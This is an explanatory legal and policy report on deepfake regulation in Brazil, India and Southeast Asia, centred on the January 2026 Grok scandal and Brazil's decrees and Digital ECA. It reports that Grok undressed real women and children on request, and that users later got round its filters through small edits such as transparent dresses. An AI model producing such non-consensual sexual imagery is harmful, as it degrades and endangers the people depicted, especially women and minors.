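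The strictest rule is a duty of care for a closed list of grave crimes, including terrorism, attacks on democracy, incitement to suicide, hate speech, human trafficking, gender-based crimes against women, and sexual crimes against children. Platforms must remove such content immediately, without waiting for a complaint. They are liable under this duty only for a "systemic failure", which means they did not use the safest measures that current technology allows for their kind of service. If a platform misses a single post, the notice rule applies instead.

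The table applies these rules to deepfakes.

| Deepfake | When the platform becomes liable |
|---|---|
| Sexual image of a child | After a notice, or without one if its safeguards fail systemically |
| Sexual image of an adult woman | After a notice. Probably also without one, for a systemic failure |
| Fake celebrity in a paid investment advertisement | Without a notice, unless it proves it acted diligently and in time |
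| Fake profile using someone's face | After a notice |
| Video of a politician confessing to an invented crime | Only after it disobeys a court order (election law has separate rules) |
| Cloned voice in a private message | Only after it disobeys a court order |

The closed list doesn't clearly protect all adults whose intimate images are shared without consent. It cites article 218-C of the Penal Code, which covers this crime, but under a heading about children and vulnerable people. A platform could argue that adults who aren't vulnerable fall outside it. Women, but not men, can rely instead on the heading for crimes against women.

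Because of the rule for private messages, the student whose classmate posted a fake nude in the 40-member Telegram group gains little from the new notice rule, since the group is probably private. She would have to rely on article 21, where the word "participants" is unhelpful, or on a decree issued in 2026. The mother who received a cloned voice note gains nothing.

A platform's duty can also depend on how it classifies a deepfake. A sexual deepfake of a woman politician injures her honour and is also a sexual crime. A platform that treats it as an insult can wait for a court order, but one that treats it as a sexual crime must act on her complaint. A defamatory video that someone pays to promote falls under both the honour rule and the presumption of fault, and the judges did not explain which prevails.

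### A longer sentence for psychological violence

Two months before the ruling, on 24 April 2025, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed Law 15,123, which amends article 147-B of the Penal Code. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 370, de 2024* (2024) lists federal deputy Jandira Feghali as the bill's author. Since 2021, article 147-B has punished causing a woman emotional harm by means such as threats, humiliation, blackmail or ridicule. The sentence of six months to two years now rises by half if the offender used AI, or any other technology that alters the victim's image or voice, according to Congresso em Foco's *Lula sanciona aumento de pena por uso de IA* (2025). This makes the maximum three years, three times that for making a sexual montage under article 216-B.

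The offence covers much that the montage article misses. The fake need not be sexual, so a cloned voice that makes a woman appear to confess to an affair could qualify. Nobody has to believe it either, so captioning his picture "fake" would not help the classmate. But the law protects only women, and prosecutors have to prove that the victim suffered emotional harm, so she may have to describe it to investigators and in court.

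The Supreme Court's closed list also includes Article 147-B. The amendment made explicit that AI fakes can amount to this crime, which strengthens the argument that platforms must look for deepfakes that degrade women even if no one has complained.

### The decrees of May 2026

Lula signed two decrees on 20 May 2026 that turned the ruling into detailed duties, and they took effect on 20 July. The one on women's safety deals with AI directly. *Decreto nº 12.976, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026) defines intimate content to include material that AI has produced or manipulated in whole or in part, which removes the argument over "participants". A platform must take such content down within two hours of a notice from the victim, her lawyer, the police, prosecutors or public defenders. It must also mark the file digitally so that its systems automatically block new uploads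 of it.

Digital marking works well against exact copies and fairly well against lightly edited ones. It doesn't stop the offender from generating a new picture of the same woman, which takes a few seconds.

Article 9 bans internet services from using AI to generate or modify intimate content of another person, and article 10 requires AI services to detect and block requests for such content. This goes beyond the Supreme Court's ruling, which concerned what users post. A picture that a chatbot generates is arguably the company's own product. The ban covers only internet applications, so it doesn't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on a personal computer.

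The companion decree covers platforms in general and protects speech more. *Decreto nº 12.975, de 20 de maio de 2026* (Diário Oficial da União, 2026) requires platforms deciding on a notice to consider context, religious freedom and whether a post is meant as criticism, satire or parody. A platform that removes a post must tell both the complainant and the user the reason and how to contest the decision, while a platform that keeps it has to tell only the complainant. The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD) enforces the decree, but it may not ask a platform to moderate individual posts or punish a platform solely for one wrong decision.

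### The Digital ECA

The Digital ECA (Law 15,211 of 2025) is named after the Estatuto da Criança e do Adolescente, Brazil's 1990 child-protection statute. The bill dated from 2022 and drew wide attention in August 2025, when the influencer Felca published a video about adults who profit from sexualised content featuring children. President Lula signed it on 17 September 2025, and it came into force on 17 March 2026. Instituto Alana, a children's rights group that supports the law, calls it a pioneering step in Latin America in *A internet não foi pensada para crianças e adolescentes. Até agora* (2026).

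The law applies to any digital product or service aimed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them, wherever the company is based. Its duties start at the design stage, according to the government's English translation (Ministry of Human Rights and Citizenship, 2025). Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent sexual exploitation, cyberbullying, incitement to self-harm and exposure to pornography, and must set privacy to the most protective level by default. Pornography sites must verify age reliably and can no longer just ask visitors to declare that they are adults. App stores and operating systems must check users' ages and pass an age signal to apps. Children up to 16 need accounts linked to a guardian's.

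The law does not mention deepfakes, but two of its articles on removal cover them. Article 27 requires services to remove and report apparent child sexual abuse and grooming that they detect. Article 29 requires them to remove content that violates children's rights as soon as the victim, a representative, prosecutors or a child-rights organisation notifies them, without a court order. Such content includes cyberbullying, so a humiliating but non-sexual deepfake of a pupil should qualify. A platform could not rely on the Supreme Court ruling's exception for offences against honour in such a case. Article 29 exempts journalism and excludes anonymous notices, and the person who posted the content can appeal. Platforms must also penalise users who abuse the reporting system.

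An undressing app that teenagers use is a "product" under the law, so both its maker and the platform where the pictures end up have duties. The maker can't avoid its duties by calling the app adults-only. *Nem apps para adultos escapam* (Mozelli, 2026) reports that the ANPD's October guide on who must comply includes apps meant for adults.

Penalties begin with a warning that gives the company up to 30 days to fix the problem. Fines can reach 10 per cent of the corporate group's revenue in Brazil. A company with no revenue there can be fined 10 to 1,000 reais per registered user, and the law caps fines at 50 million reais (roughly $10 million) per violation. The ANPD imposes warnings and fines, but only a judge can suspend or ban a service, if necessary by ordering internet providers to block it. Foreign companies must keep a legal representative in Brazil, and their local branches are liable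 for the fines.

Enforcing these rules was a large change for the ANPD, which Congress had created to supervise the handling of personal data. O Popular's *Lula sanciona ECA Digital contra adultização nas redes sociais* reports that on the day Lula signed the law, he also issued a provisional measure that made the ANPD a full regulatory agency, with a bigger budget and new specialist staff.

### Enforcement by late 2026

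The agency started with age checks. In June 2026 it began monitoring Apple, Google and Microsoft over age signals, according to TeleSíntese's *ECA Digital* (2026). Nine days later it added 18 pornography sites that together account for 98 per cent of such traffic in Brazil (TeleSíntese, *ANPD inicia fiscalização de sites pornográficos*, 2026). That figure does not cover small undressing apps, which users mostly find through advertisements and private channels.

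The hardest test came on 12 August, when the ANPD ordered Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to switch off live video in Brazil. The order came three weeks after the suicide of a 13-year-old girl in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul. Officials wanted to stop violence against minors and the coercion of children on the service. Agência Brasil's *Discord suspende lives para atender medidas determinadas pela ANPD* (2026) reports that Discord turned off its video features on 17 August, the deadline, while text and audio kept working. It could restore video only with the agency's permission. Maffi's *Discord recorre da suspensão de lives pela ANPD* (2026) reports that the company appealed, called the order disproportionate and offered a compliance plan instead.

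It is debatable whether the ANPD had this power, because the law allows only judges to suspend a service. The agency can reply that it imposed a preventive measure on one feature, not a penalty on the company. But the feature became unavailable to every adult user in the country, with no end date. *O caso Discord e o teatro de segurança da ANPD* (Haikal and Becker, 2026), written by two lawyers in December, questions the agency's authority and the order's proportionality, and calls the episode security theatre. If courts accept the ANPD's approach, the agency could use the same kind of order to switch off an image generator that produces sexual deepfakes of children, without first asking a judge.

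On 25 August, the ANPD (2026) fined TikTok 153.7 million reais (roughly $30 million) over its handling of children's data, the agency's biggest fine of the period. It used the general data protection law, which has been in force since 2020. The ANPD does not appear to have fined anyone under the Digital ECA by early December, which isn't surprising after less than nine months because the law guarantees companies a full defence before any penalty.

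None of these actions concerned deepfakes, although the ANPD had already acted against Grok in January, before the Digital ECA applied. In October it opened a channel for complaints under the two decrees. Staff will analyse reports together and look at individual ones only in exceptional cases (Macia, 2026, *ANPD abre canal para denúncias contra redes sociais*). This follows from the ban on moderating single posts. A woman who wants one picture removed still has to ask the platform and, if it refuses, go to court.

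### Remedy or private censorship

Supporters of the change argue that the old rule put the burden on the wrong person. Dias Toffoli and Luiz Fux, the two judges who led the cases, called article 19 an undue immunity and saw no reason for companies to wait for a judge before removing unlawful material. Sexual deepfakes are the supporters' strongest example, because the image does its damage in hours and a lawsuit takes weeks. There is also almost no legitimate reason to publish a fake nude of someone without consent, so a platform that deletes too many of them does little harm.

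The general notice rule is harder to defend because it covers every kind of crime and nearly every civil wrong. ARTIGO 19 (2025), the Brazilian office of a free-speech organisation whose name is unrelated to the statute, concluded that the ruling had turned the old exception for intimate images into the general rule, apart from offences against honour. A businessman who dislikes an exposé can't use the notice rule by calling it defamation, but he can try calling it a breach of privacy or a misuse of his personal data, and a company moderator will have to decide whether the label is honest.

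The ruling also gives platforms the usual incentive to delete too much. An author can ask a court to restore a post that a platform removed under the duty of care, but the platform owes no compensation. The defence of reasonable doubt, the most important addition the judges made in 2026, reduces this incentive. They did not adopt other proposed limits. According to Baker McKenzie, the final text has no detailed requirements for a valid notice, no deadlines and no condition that content be manifestly illegal before the duty of care applies. Fux, André Mendonça and Kassio Nunes Marques were outvoted on that last condition.

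Another dispute is whether the court or Congress should write such rules. Mendonça, Nunes Marques and Edson Fachin dissented in 2025, and Nunes Marques wanted to leave the subject to Congress. The court's list resembles a statute, with a closed catalogue of crimes and a 60-day compliance deadline. But Congress had failed for years to pass a platform bill, partly because technology companies lobbied heavily, and in 2026 the judges again asked it to legislate.

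The same objection applies more strongly to the decrees, because a president may only fill in the details of existing law. Esperidião Amin, an opposition senator, wants Congress to suspend the platform decree, arguing that it encourages prior censorship by pushing companies to remove posts as a precaution (Senado Federal, *Para Amin, decreto sobre plataformas na internet estimula censura prévia*, 2026). The industry group ABLE has gone to court, saying that the government did no impact analysis and that the rules could drive out small platforms and favour the giants (Machado da Costa, *Governo regulou big techs no escuro, diz ação*, 2026). The platform decree lets the ANPD set lighter duties for small companies, but until it does, they have the same duties as Meta.

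The Supreme Court's 2026 text recognises the executive's authority to regulate the matter, which helps the government defend most of the decrees. It helps less with the ban on generating intimate images, because neither article 19 nor the ruling covers what AI tools produce. If a court strikes down that ban, the alternatives would be the Digital ECA, which protects only children, or the AI bill still before Congress.

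## The Grok image scandal, January 2026

Brazil's May 2026 ban on generating intimate images followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X. In late December 2025, Grok began editing photographs to undress people when users asked, and posting the results publicly. It did this everywhere at once, so the episode is close to a natural experiment in regulation. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, while India and Brazil left it running and made demands of the company.

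### How the editing worked

X users could reply to a photograph, tag Grok's account and type an instruction such as "Put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. The editing feature dates from 29 December, according to a report by The Independent republished on Newswav. Demand rose sharply two days later, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before, in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

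According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making a sexual deepfake used to take four steps: finding a tool, collecting photographs of the target, generating the fake in private and publishing it elsewhere. The engineer in the Assam case took all four steps and paid for his generators. On X, a user could do all of this with a single reply to a woman's photograph, and her own followers could see the result underneath it.

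xAI had very few people working to prevent this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

### Counting the images

The two main estimates differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. The New York Times team ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether they were sexual. The team checked a selection by hand and concluded that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, probably showed sexualized women.

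The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, checked a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January for sexualized images of men, women and children. It found 12,995, or 65 per cent. At that rate, about 3 million of an estimated 4.6 million images were sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

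The CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothes such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. An ordinary beach picture would count. Neither definition depends on consent, so both totals probably include some pictures that people requested of themselves.

The sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, which extrapolates to about 23,000 overall. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, so Vergnolle's "at least" 23,000 is too strong. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2 per cent of more than 20,000 images showed people who looked 18 or younger. That is four times the CCDH's share, but it includes non-sexual images.

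Even the lowest estimate is enormous by earlier standards. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. (Videos are harder to make than stills, so the comparison flatters the forum a little.)

### What xAI changed

On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. This cut the number of images sharply, but people could still buy the feature. On 14 January X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for images of real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

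Neither step applied to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualized images of children in the CCDH sample were still on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

X also said its image tool would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). A user's access therefore depended on how X interpreted local law, which is far from clear in countries whose older laws cover fake nudes only through obscenity. An Indian or Nigerian court might well decide that a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't obscene, even though she never agreed to it.

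### Indonesia

Indonesia became the first country to block Grok when its Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs cut off access on 10 January. The ministry also summoned X to explain itself and asked for concrete technical safeguards. The minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. The ministry initially found that Grok had no effective way to stop users making pornography from photographs of Indonesians, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026).

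The legal basis was Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which governs private "electronic system operators", a term that includes foreign websites and apps serving Indonesian users. These operators must register with the ministry, which briefly blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the game store Steam in July 2022 for not registering. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) identifies Article 9 as the main provision in the Grok case. Article 9 requires operators to make sure their systems don't contain, facilitate or spread prohibited content.

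The word "facilitate" matters because it covers toolmakers as well as hosts. Prohibited content includes anything that breaks Indonesian law, unsettles the public or disturbs public order. An operator normally has 24 hours to obey a takedown order, or four hours in urgent cases, which include child sexual abuse material. If it doesn't comply, the ministry can tell internet providers to block the whole service, and no judge is involved at any stage.

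The power to block comes from Article 40 of the electronic-transactions (ITE) law, as amended in 2016. The 2024 amendment also lets the government order an operator to change its system, which might have suited the Grok case better, but the ministry's public statements relied on the older regulation.

By 13 January, X had told the ministry that users would not be able to use Grok for pornography and that X would act against accounts that misused it, according to *Indonesia takes hard line against Musk over deepfakes* (Tanamal, 2026). X Corp later sent a written commitment listing steps to improve the service and prevent misuse. On 31 January, the ministry announced that it would restore access on that condition. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge of supervising digital services, described the commitment as "the basis for the evaluation, not the end of the monitoring process" (MARKETECH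 APAC, 2026). He said that the ministry could suspend Grok again if it found violations.

### Malaysia

According to TechNode Global (2026), the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January, before it acted. It demanded effective technical and moderation safeguards and cited section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. Since 2022, Parliament had replaced "offensive" with "grossly offensive" in that section and raised the maximum fine tenfold to 500,000 ringgit.

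The commentary *Grok* (Trajano, 2026), from a Singapore research school, explains that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting bad images after Grok had made them. The MCMC wanted Grok to refuse to make such images, and it restricted access to the tool on 11 January. The commission usually blocks sites under section 263 of the same Act, which requires internet providers to help prevent offences when it asks in writing.

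Malaysia also had a new law for this kind of problem, the Online Safety Act, which had come into force on 1 January 2026, ten days before the block. The Act requires licensed platforms to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, protect children, provide a way to report content, and write an online safety plan. Harmful content includes obscene and indecent material, harassment, financial fraud and child sexual abuse material. Platforms must make financial fraud and child sexual abuse material inaccessible as a priority. A company that fails in its duties faces a penalty of up to 10 million ringgit (about $2.5 million), and a tribunal hears appeals.

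The Act would have suited the case because it regulates how a platform is run and doesn't require proof that a particular user meant to annoy or harass someone. But its duties fall on licensed services, and the licensing rules for social networks apply only to those with at least eight million users in Malaysia. X had told the regulator in 2025 that it had fewer. It is also less clear how the Act, which regulates what people encounter on a platform, would apply to images that someone makes in Grok's own app and keeps. The MCMC's January statements relied on the older section 233.

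On 13 January Malaysia said it would also take legal action against X and xAI (LexisNexis, *Grok AI issue*, 2026). No outcome seems to be public. Officials met X on 21 January and lifted the block two days later, after X said it had added safety measures.

### The Philippines

The Philippine government announced its ban on 15 January, a day after X tightened its rules. Officials treated the undressing feature as a cybercrime and a form of online sexual abuse of children, according to Trajano. The National Telecommunications Commission blocked Grok within 24 hours of the government's request.

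xAI offered more here than it seems to have offered anywhere else. It promised to disable the image and content manipulation features that could produce deepfakes, and to exclude pornography completely, according to the Manila Bulletin (2026). AFP described this as a change to suit the local market. The authorities lifted the ban on 21 January after several agencies had carried out a technical assessment, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026).

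### India

India was the first of these countries to act. On 2 January the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology wrote to X's chief compliance officer in the country, accusing X of failing in its duties under the Information Technology Act and the 2021 rules. It demanded a report within 72 hours on what X had done to stop people making and posting obscene material with Grok (The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content*). The ministry warned that X could lose its safe harbour under section 79 of the Act, and later extended the deadline for the report to 7 January.

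X replied that it was "in compliance" with Indian law. An official complained that the company had given no specifics, according to LexisNexis' *X tells IT Ministry it is ‘in compliance’ with Indian law* (2026). X said it had blocked the posts the government had flagged and would act against accounts that prompted Grok to make such images. Officials still could not tell what would change in Grok itself, so they sent a second notice (Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns*). The government does not appear to have penalized X. The next month, it issued new rules on synthetic media.

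The threat to remove X's safe harbour under section 79 was weaker than it sounded, because the section protects an intermediary only if it does not select or modify what it transmits. Grok modified the photograph and posted the result from an account the company runs. X arguably never had safe harbour for those posts, so losing it would have affected only its liability for other content on the platform.

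### Brazil

On 20 January, Brazil's Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF), National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon) and data protection agency (ANPD) sent X's Brazilian subsidiary a joint recommendation. They argued that X is a co-author of a Grok deepfake and not just its carrier, because the company's own tool makes the image from a user's prompt, so article 19 of the Marco Civil probably doesn't protect X. If a court disagreed, they would rely on the duty of care in the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling.

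They also cited consumer law, which makes suppliers liable for unsafe services, and the crime of psychological violence against women. The Digital ECA would not take effect for another eight weeks.

The ANPD based its own case on the general data protection law. ANPD (2026) treated a synthetic picture of an identifiable person as that person's data, so generating one counts as processing the data and needs a legal ground. A woman who posts a holiday photograph has not published it for use in making sexual images, and the agency found no legal ground for this use. The argument also protects people who have never used X, because it applies to anyone identifiable in the picture.

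The agency also said that the output is sensitive data, which is subject to stricter conditions, when the system uses biometric data. This is more debatable, and IAPP asked whether synthetic images now count as biometric data. Software that redraws a body doesn't necessarily measure the face to identify anyone. But the misuse of the holiday photograph is enough for the case without this point.

ANPD staff also tested free versions of Grok between 9 and 16 January, using pictures of one of their own colleagues and none of children. In the first test, they asked the Grok website for an explicit nude of a named person without supplying a photograph. Grok made the images but blurred them and blocked the download, and it did not remove the blur when asked. After the tests, the authorities judged the measures X had announced to be insufficient.

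The three authorities recommended that X immediately stop Grok from sexualizing children or non-consenting adults, in every version and payment plan, and set up within 30 days a way to find and delete such images already on X. X replied that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. On 11 February the authorities found this inadequate, because X had provided no evidence that its measures worked and early tests still produced sexualized content. ANPD and Senacon turned the recommendation into an order and gave X five working days to submit proof, while the MPF demanded monthly reports on removals and suspensions (Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026)).

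There seems to have been no fine over Grok by early December. The ANPD has since widened its monitoring under the May decree to other AI tools that alter images. Its plan includes the app stores, because their operators know which of these apps reach the most people (ANPD (2026)).

| Country | First formal step | Legal basis | Main demand | Company's response | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2 January, IT ministry notice | IT Act and 2021 rules | Report within 72 hours, later extended to 7 January | Said it complied. Removed flagged posts | Second notice, no known penalty |
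| Malaysia | 3 January, MCMC notice. Block on 11 January | Section 233 of the 1998 Act | Safeguards that prevent harmful images | Relied on user reports, then added safety measures | Block lifted 23 January |
| Indonesia | 10 January, ministry block | Ministerial Regulation 5/2020 | Explanation and technical safeguards | Written commitment | Block lifted on conditions, announced 31 January |
| Philippines | 15 January, ban announced. Block on 16 January | Officials cited cybercrime and child abuse | Safeguards against abusive images | Promised to disable image manipulation | Block lifted 21 January |
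| Brazil | 20 January, joint recommendation | Data protection, consumer, child-protection and criminal law | Stop the images at once. Delete old ones | Deleted posts, suspended accounts, gave no proof | Binding order on 11 February, no known closure |

### Did blocking change the product?

The blocks may have contributed to X's tighter rules of 14 January, which came four days after Indonesia acted. But India had already sent its notice, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation on 12 January that could end in a fine of 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. X never said which of these prompted the change. It had introduced the paywall on 8 January, before any country had imposed a block.

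The Philippine block is easier to judge because X had already tightened its rules. Within five days, the block led xAI to promise to remove a specific feature, which India's letters didn't achieve. Whether xAI kept that promise is unclear, since none of the three governments appears to have published the text of the undertaking it received or any test results after reopening.

Blocking also missed the main place where the harm happened. *Grok blocked* (2026), from Nusantara Notes, a newsletter about Indonesia, reports that its author could still use Grok inside X on 12 January, because the government had not blocked X. This is one person's experience, but it fits how the product is built. An internet provider can block Grok's own website fairly easily, but Grok's replies on X arrive mixed in with the rest of X's content. To stop them, the ministry would have had to block X or get its cooperation.

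The block was still of some use because it covered Grok's separate app and website, which X's own restrictions had left open. Users could get around it with a virtual private network, but the extra step probably deters people acting on a whim. The block did nothing about users abroad. A man in another country could still take an Indonesian woman's photograph from X, use Grok to undress her in it and post the result, and the block would only make it harder for her to see.

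The best evidence on whether the promises held comes from Fontana and colleagues, who sampled Grok's public replies on X from 19 February to 27 March, after all three blocks had ended. They analysed 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these (3.05 per cent), a user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied. Excluding the 57 cases in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves, the share was 2.94 per cent. An AI model flagged likely cases and a human reviewer checked each one.

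That is far below the CCDH's 65 per cent, but the two figures aren't comparable. The CCDH counted every sexualized image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only those that also had an explicit request. They also couldn't examine conversations whose images had disappeared, some of which X may have removed. The improvement was probably large, but probably smaller than the figures suggest.

X's January restriction was certainly incomplete. About 5 per cent of the 1,526 cases involved a request for swimwear, the only kind of clothing X had ruled out by name. Users got much of the rest through small edits, such as opening buttons or making a dress transparent. Nine users accounted for a fifth of all cases. X had told both Indonesia and India that it would act against abusive accounts, and suspending those nine would have been an easy way to do so.

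The study covers only what Grok posted on X. In June 2026, International Business Times UK reported that explicit AI-generated content was still available on Grok (*Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*).

Europe was slower and has not obtained a tested fix either. The European Commission opened an investigation in January that was still open on 3 December, according to Vergnolle. An EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect that week. Ofcom had not issued a provisional finding as of October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), and it would need a court order to have X blocked.

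### Early movers or unchecked power

Trajano sees the Southeast Asian blocks as a turning point, in which countries that usually adopt rules late acted before richer ones. In her account, the three governments already had the legal and technical means because they had blocked pornography and gambling sites for years. She rejects religious conservatism as an explanation, since other religious societies did nothing similar. The governments also made the blocks temporary and tied them to safeguards.

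There are good reasons for blocking the chatbot. Sexual deepfakes need a fast response, and the blocks caused other users little trouble. They lasted 5, 12 and about 22 days, and people could use plenty of other chatbots.

The objection is that the governments could act so fast because nobody had to approve the decision. A rule against content that "disturbs public order" can be used against a protest as easily as against an undressing tool. In 2019 Indonesia's government slowed and then cut mobile internet in Papua during protests against racism. Jakarta's administrative court ruled this unlawful in June 2020, months after access had been restored, but the Constitutional Court upheld the blocking power itself in 2021. In 2014 the Philippine Supreme Court struck down a clause of the cybercrime law that let the justice department block online material without a judge's approval.

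Trajano also worries that fragmented regulation will leave people in countries that don't act with the weakest protection. X has promised to stop Grok from undressing people in images wherever this is illegal, so a country without a clear law, or without a regulator that X takes seriously, could get weaker safeguards.

On balance, the January blocks look justified, mainly because the harm was so clear and the interruption so short. Requiring a judge to confirm them within a week would have made them much harder to abuse without slowing them down. Brazil, by contrast, left Grok running while Brazilian tests were still producing sexualized images, which is a serious failing. But it set out its legal arguments and test results in documents that X, or anyone else, could challenge in court.

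## India's synthetic media rules, February 2026

A month after its letters to X about Grok, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued the country's first binding rules on synthetic media. They amend the 2021 rules that intermediaries must follow to keep their safe harbour, so Parliament did not have to pass a law. MeitY's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) appeared in the government gazette on 10 February and took effect on 20 February. *Synthetic Information Related Amendments to Intermediary Guidelines* (2026), from the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, calls the ten-day gap an aggressive timeline.

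Some Indian newspapers were still calling the rules a proposal six months later. On 6 August Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told the lower house of Parliament that they were already in force, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The same day The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) reported them as a draft, and a day later Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, wrote about what would happen "if these changes take effect". The ministry had a separate draft open for comment that spring, which may explain the mix-up.

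### What counts as synthetic

The rules regulate "synthetically generated information", which is audio or visual material created or altered artificially or algorithmically with a computer that appears real and shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take for real.

The definition excludes written text, so it doesn't cover a chatbot's article full of invented quotations. It doesn't cover a cartoon of a minister either, because nobody would mistake it for footage. The definition doesn't mention AI, so it does cover a convincing montage made by hand in photo-editing software. It would also cover a picture like the one the Bandung student posted of two Indonesian presidents kissing, because it looked like a photograph, even though she said she had made it with AI.

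The definition has three exclusions. The first covers routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, if it does not materially change the meaning of the original. The second covers the ordinary preparation of documents, presentations, training materials and research, including hypothetical examples, unless the result is a false document or false electronic record. The third covers work done only to improve accessibility, quality, translation or searchability, without generating or altering any material part of the original. A day after publishing the rules, the ministry released an FAQ that repeated these points for educational material and technical corrections, according to ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling*.

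These exclusions are sensible, but they depend on good faith and on whether an edit changed the meaning. A human editor can judge that, but detection software mostly can't, which causes problems later.

### What toolmakers and platforms must do

Any intermediary whose service can create or spread synthetic media must take "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users from making or sharing unlawful material. The rules list four kinds: sexual material, including child abuse and non-consensual intimate imagery; false documents; material on obtaining explosives or weapons; and false depictions of a person or event that are likely to deceive.

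The sexual category also includes anything "invasive of another person's privacy, including bodily privacy". This could cover the bikini pictures that Grok made, which an Indian court might not have found obscene. But the ban applies to synthetic media that violates any law in force "and includes any such" material on the list. If "such" refers to the unlawful material, the list only gives examples, and a bikini picture would still have to break some other law.

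All lawful synthetic content must be labelled. Labels on pictures and videos must be prominent and easy to notice, and audio must begin with a spoken or other audible disclosure. The file must also carry permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism "to the extent technically feasible", including a unique identifier for the service that made or altered it. An intermediary may not enable anyone to change, suppress or remove the label or metadata. This restriction applies only to intermediaries, so a user who crops out the label or takes a screenshot does not break this particular rule.

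Before a post goes up, social networks with more than five million registered users in India, which the rules call significant social media intermediaries, must also ask the user to declare whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and show a label if the user declares that it is synthetic or the check finds that it is. Deepfake Watch, the Indian fact-checkers' newsletter, said the labelling duty in the earlier draft didn't cover private and unpublished material (Deepfake Watch). The final rules refer to "any information" uploaded or published. That leaves WhatsApp's position unclear, because it can't read its users' encrypted messages and so can't check their declarations on its own servers.

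Intermediaries must also remind users of the rules every three months. Services that offer generation tools must warn users that misuse can lead to prosecution, account suspension and disclosure of their identity.

The rules shortened every deadline for removing content.

| What starts the clock | Limit before | Limit from 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or official notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
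| Complaint by the person shown, or on their behalf, about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour limit covers both intimate imagery, for which it is better known, and impersonation, including "artificially morphed images". A politician who objects to an AI parody can therefore try the same complaint form as a student whose classmate has used AI to make a nude image of her, and the platform has two hours to decide which kind of case it has received.

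A platform that breaks the rules loses its safe harbour but faces no fine. Under the labelling duties, a large platform fails in its due diligence, and so loses safe harbour, if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic media that breaks the rules. A platform does not lose its safe harbour by removing material under the rules, including with automated tools.

### From the October 2025 draft

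The ministry published a draft on 22 October 2025 and took comments until 6 November. Its most criticised requirement was that labels cover at least 10 per cent of the picture or the first 10 per cent of an audio clip (Rana). The final version replaced this with the "prominent" standard.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses and published *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), had asked for changes to the draft. It welcomed the new label, the exclusions for routine editing and the limit to audio and visual content. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital rights group, had wanted the ministry to withdraw the draft, WITNESS reported at the time. According to CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*, the group warned of overbroad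 censorship, privacy violations and a chilling effect on lawful speech.

The final rules also include a duty to block unlawful material before anyone can make or share it, disclosure of users' identities to complainants, and shorter deadlines, none of which were in the draft. The ministry listened to feedback on the draft, but added the harshest provisions without consultation.

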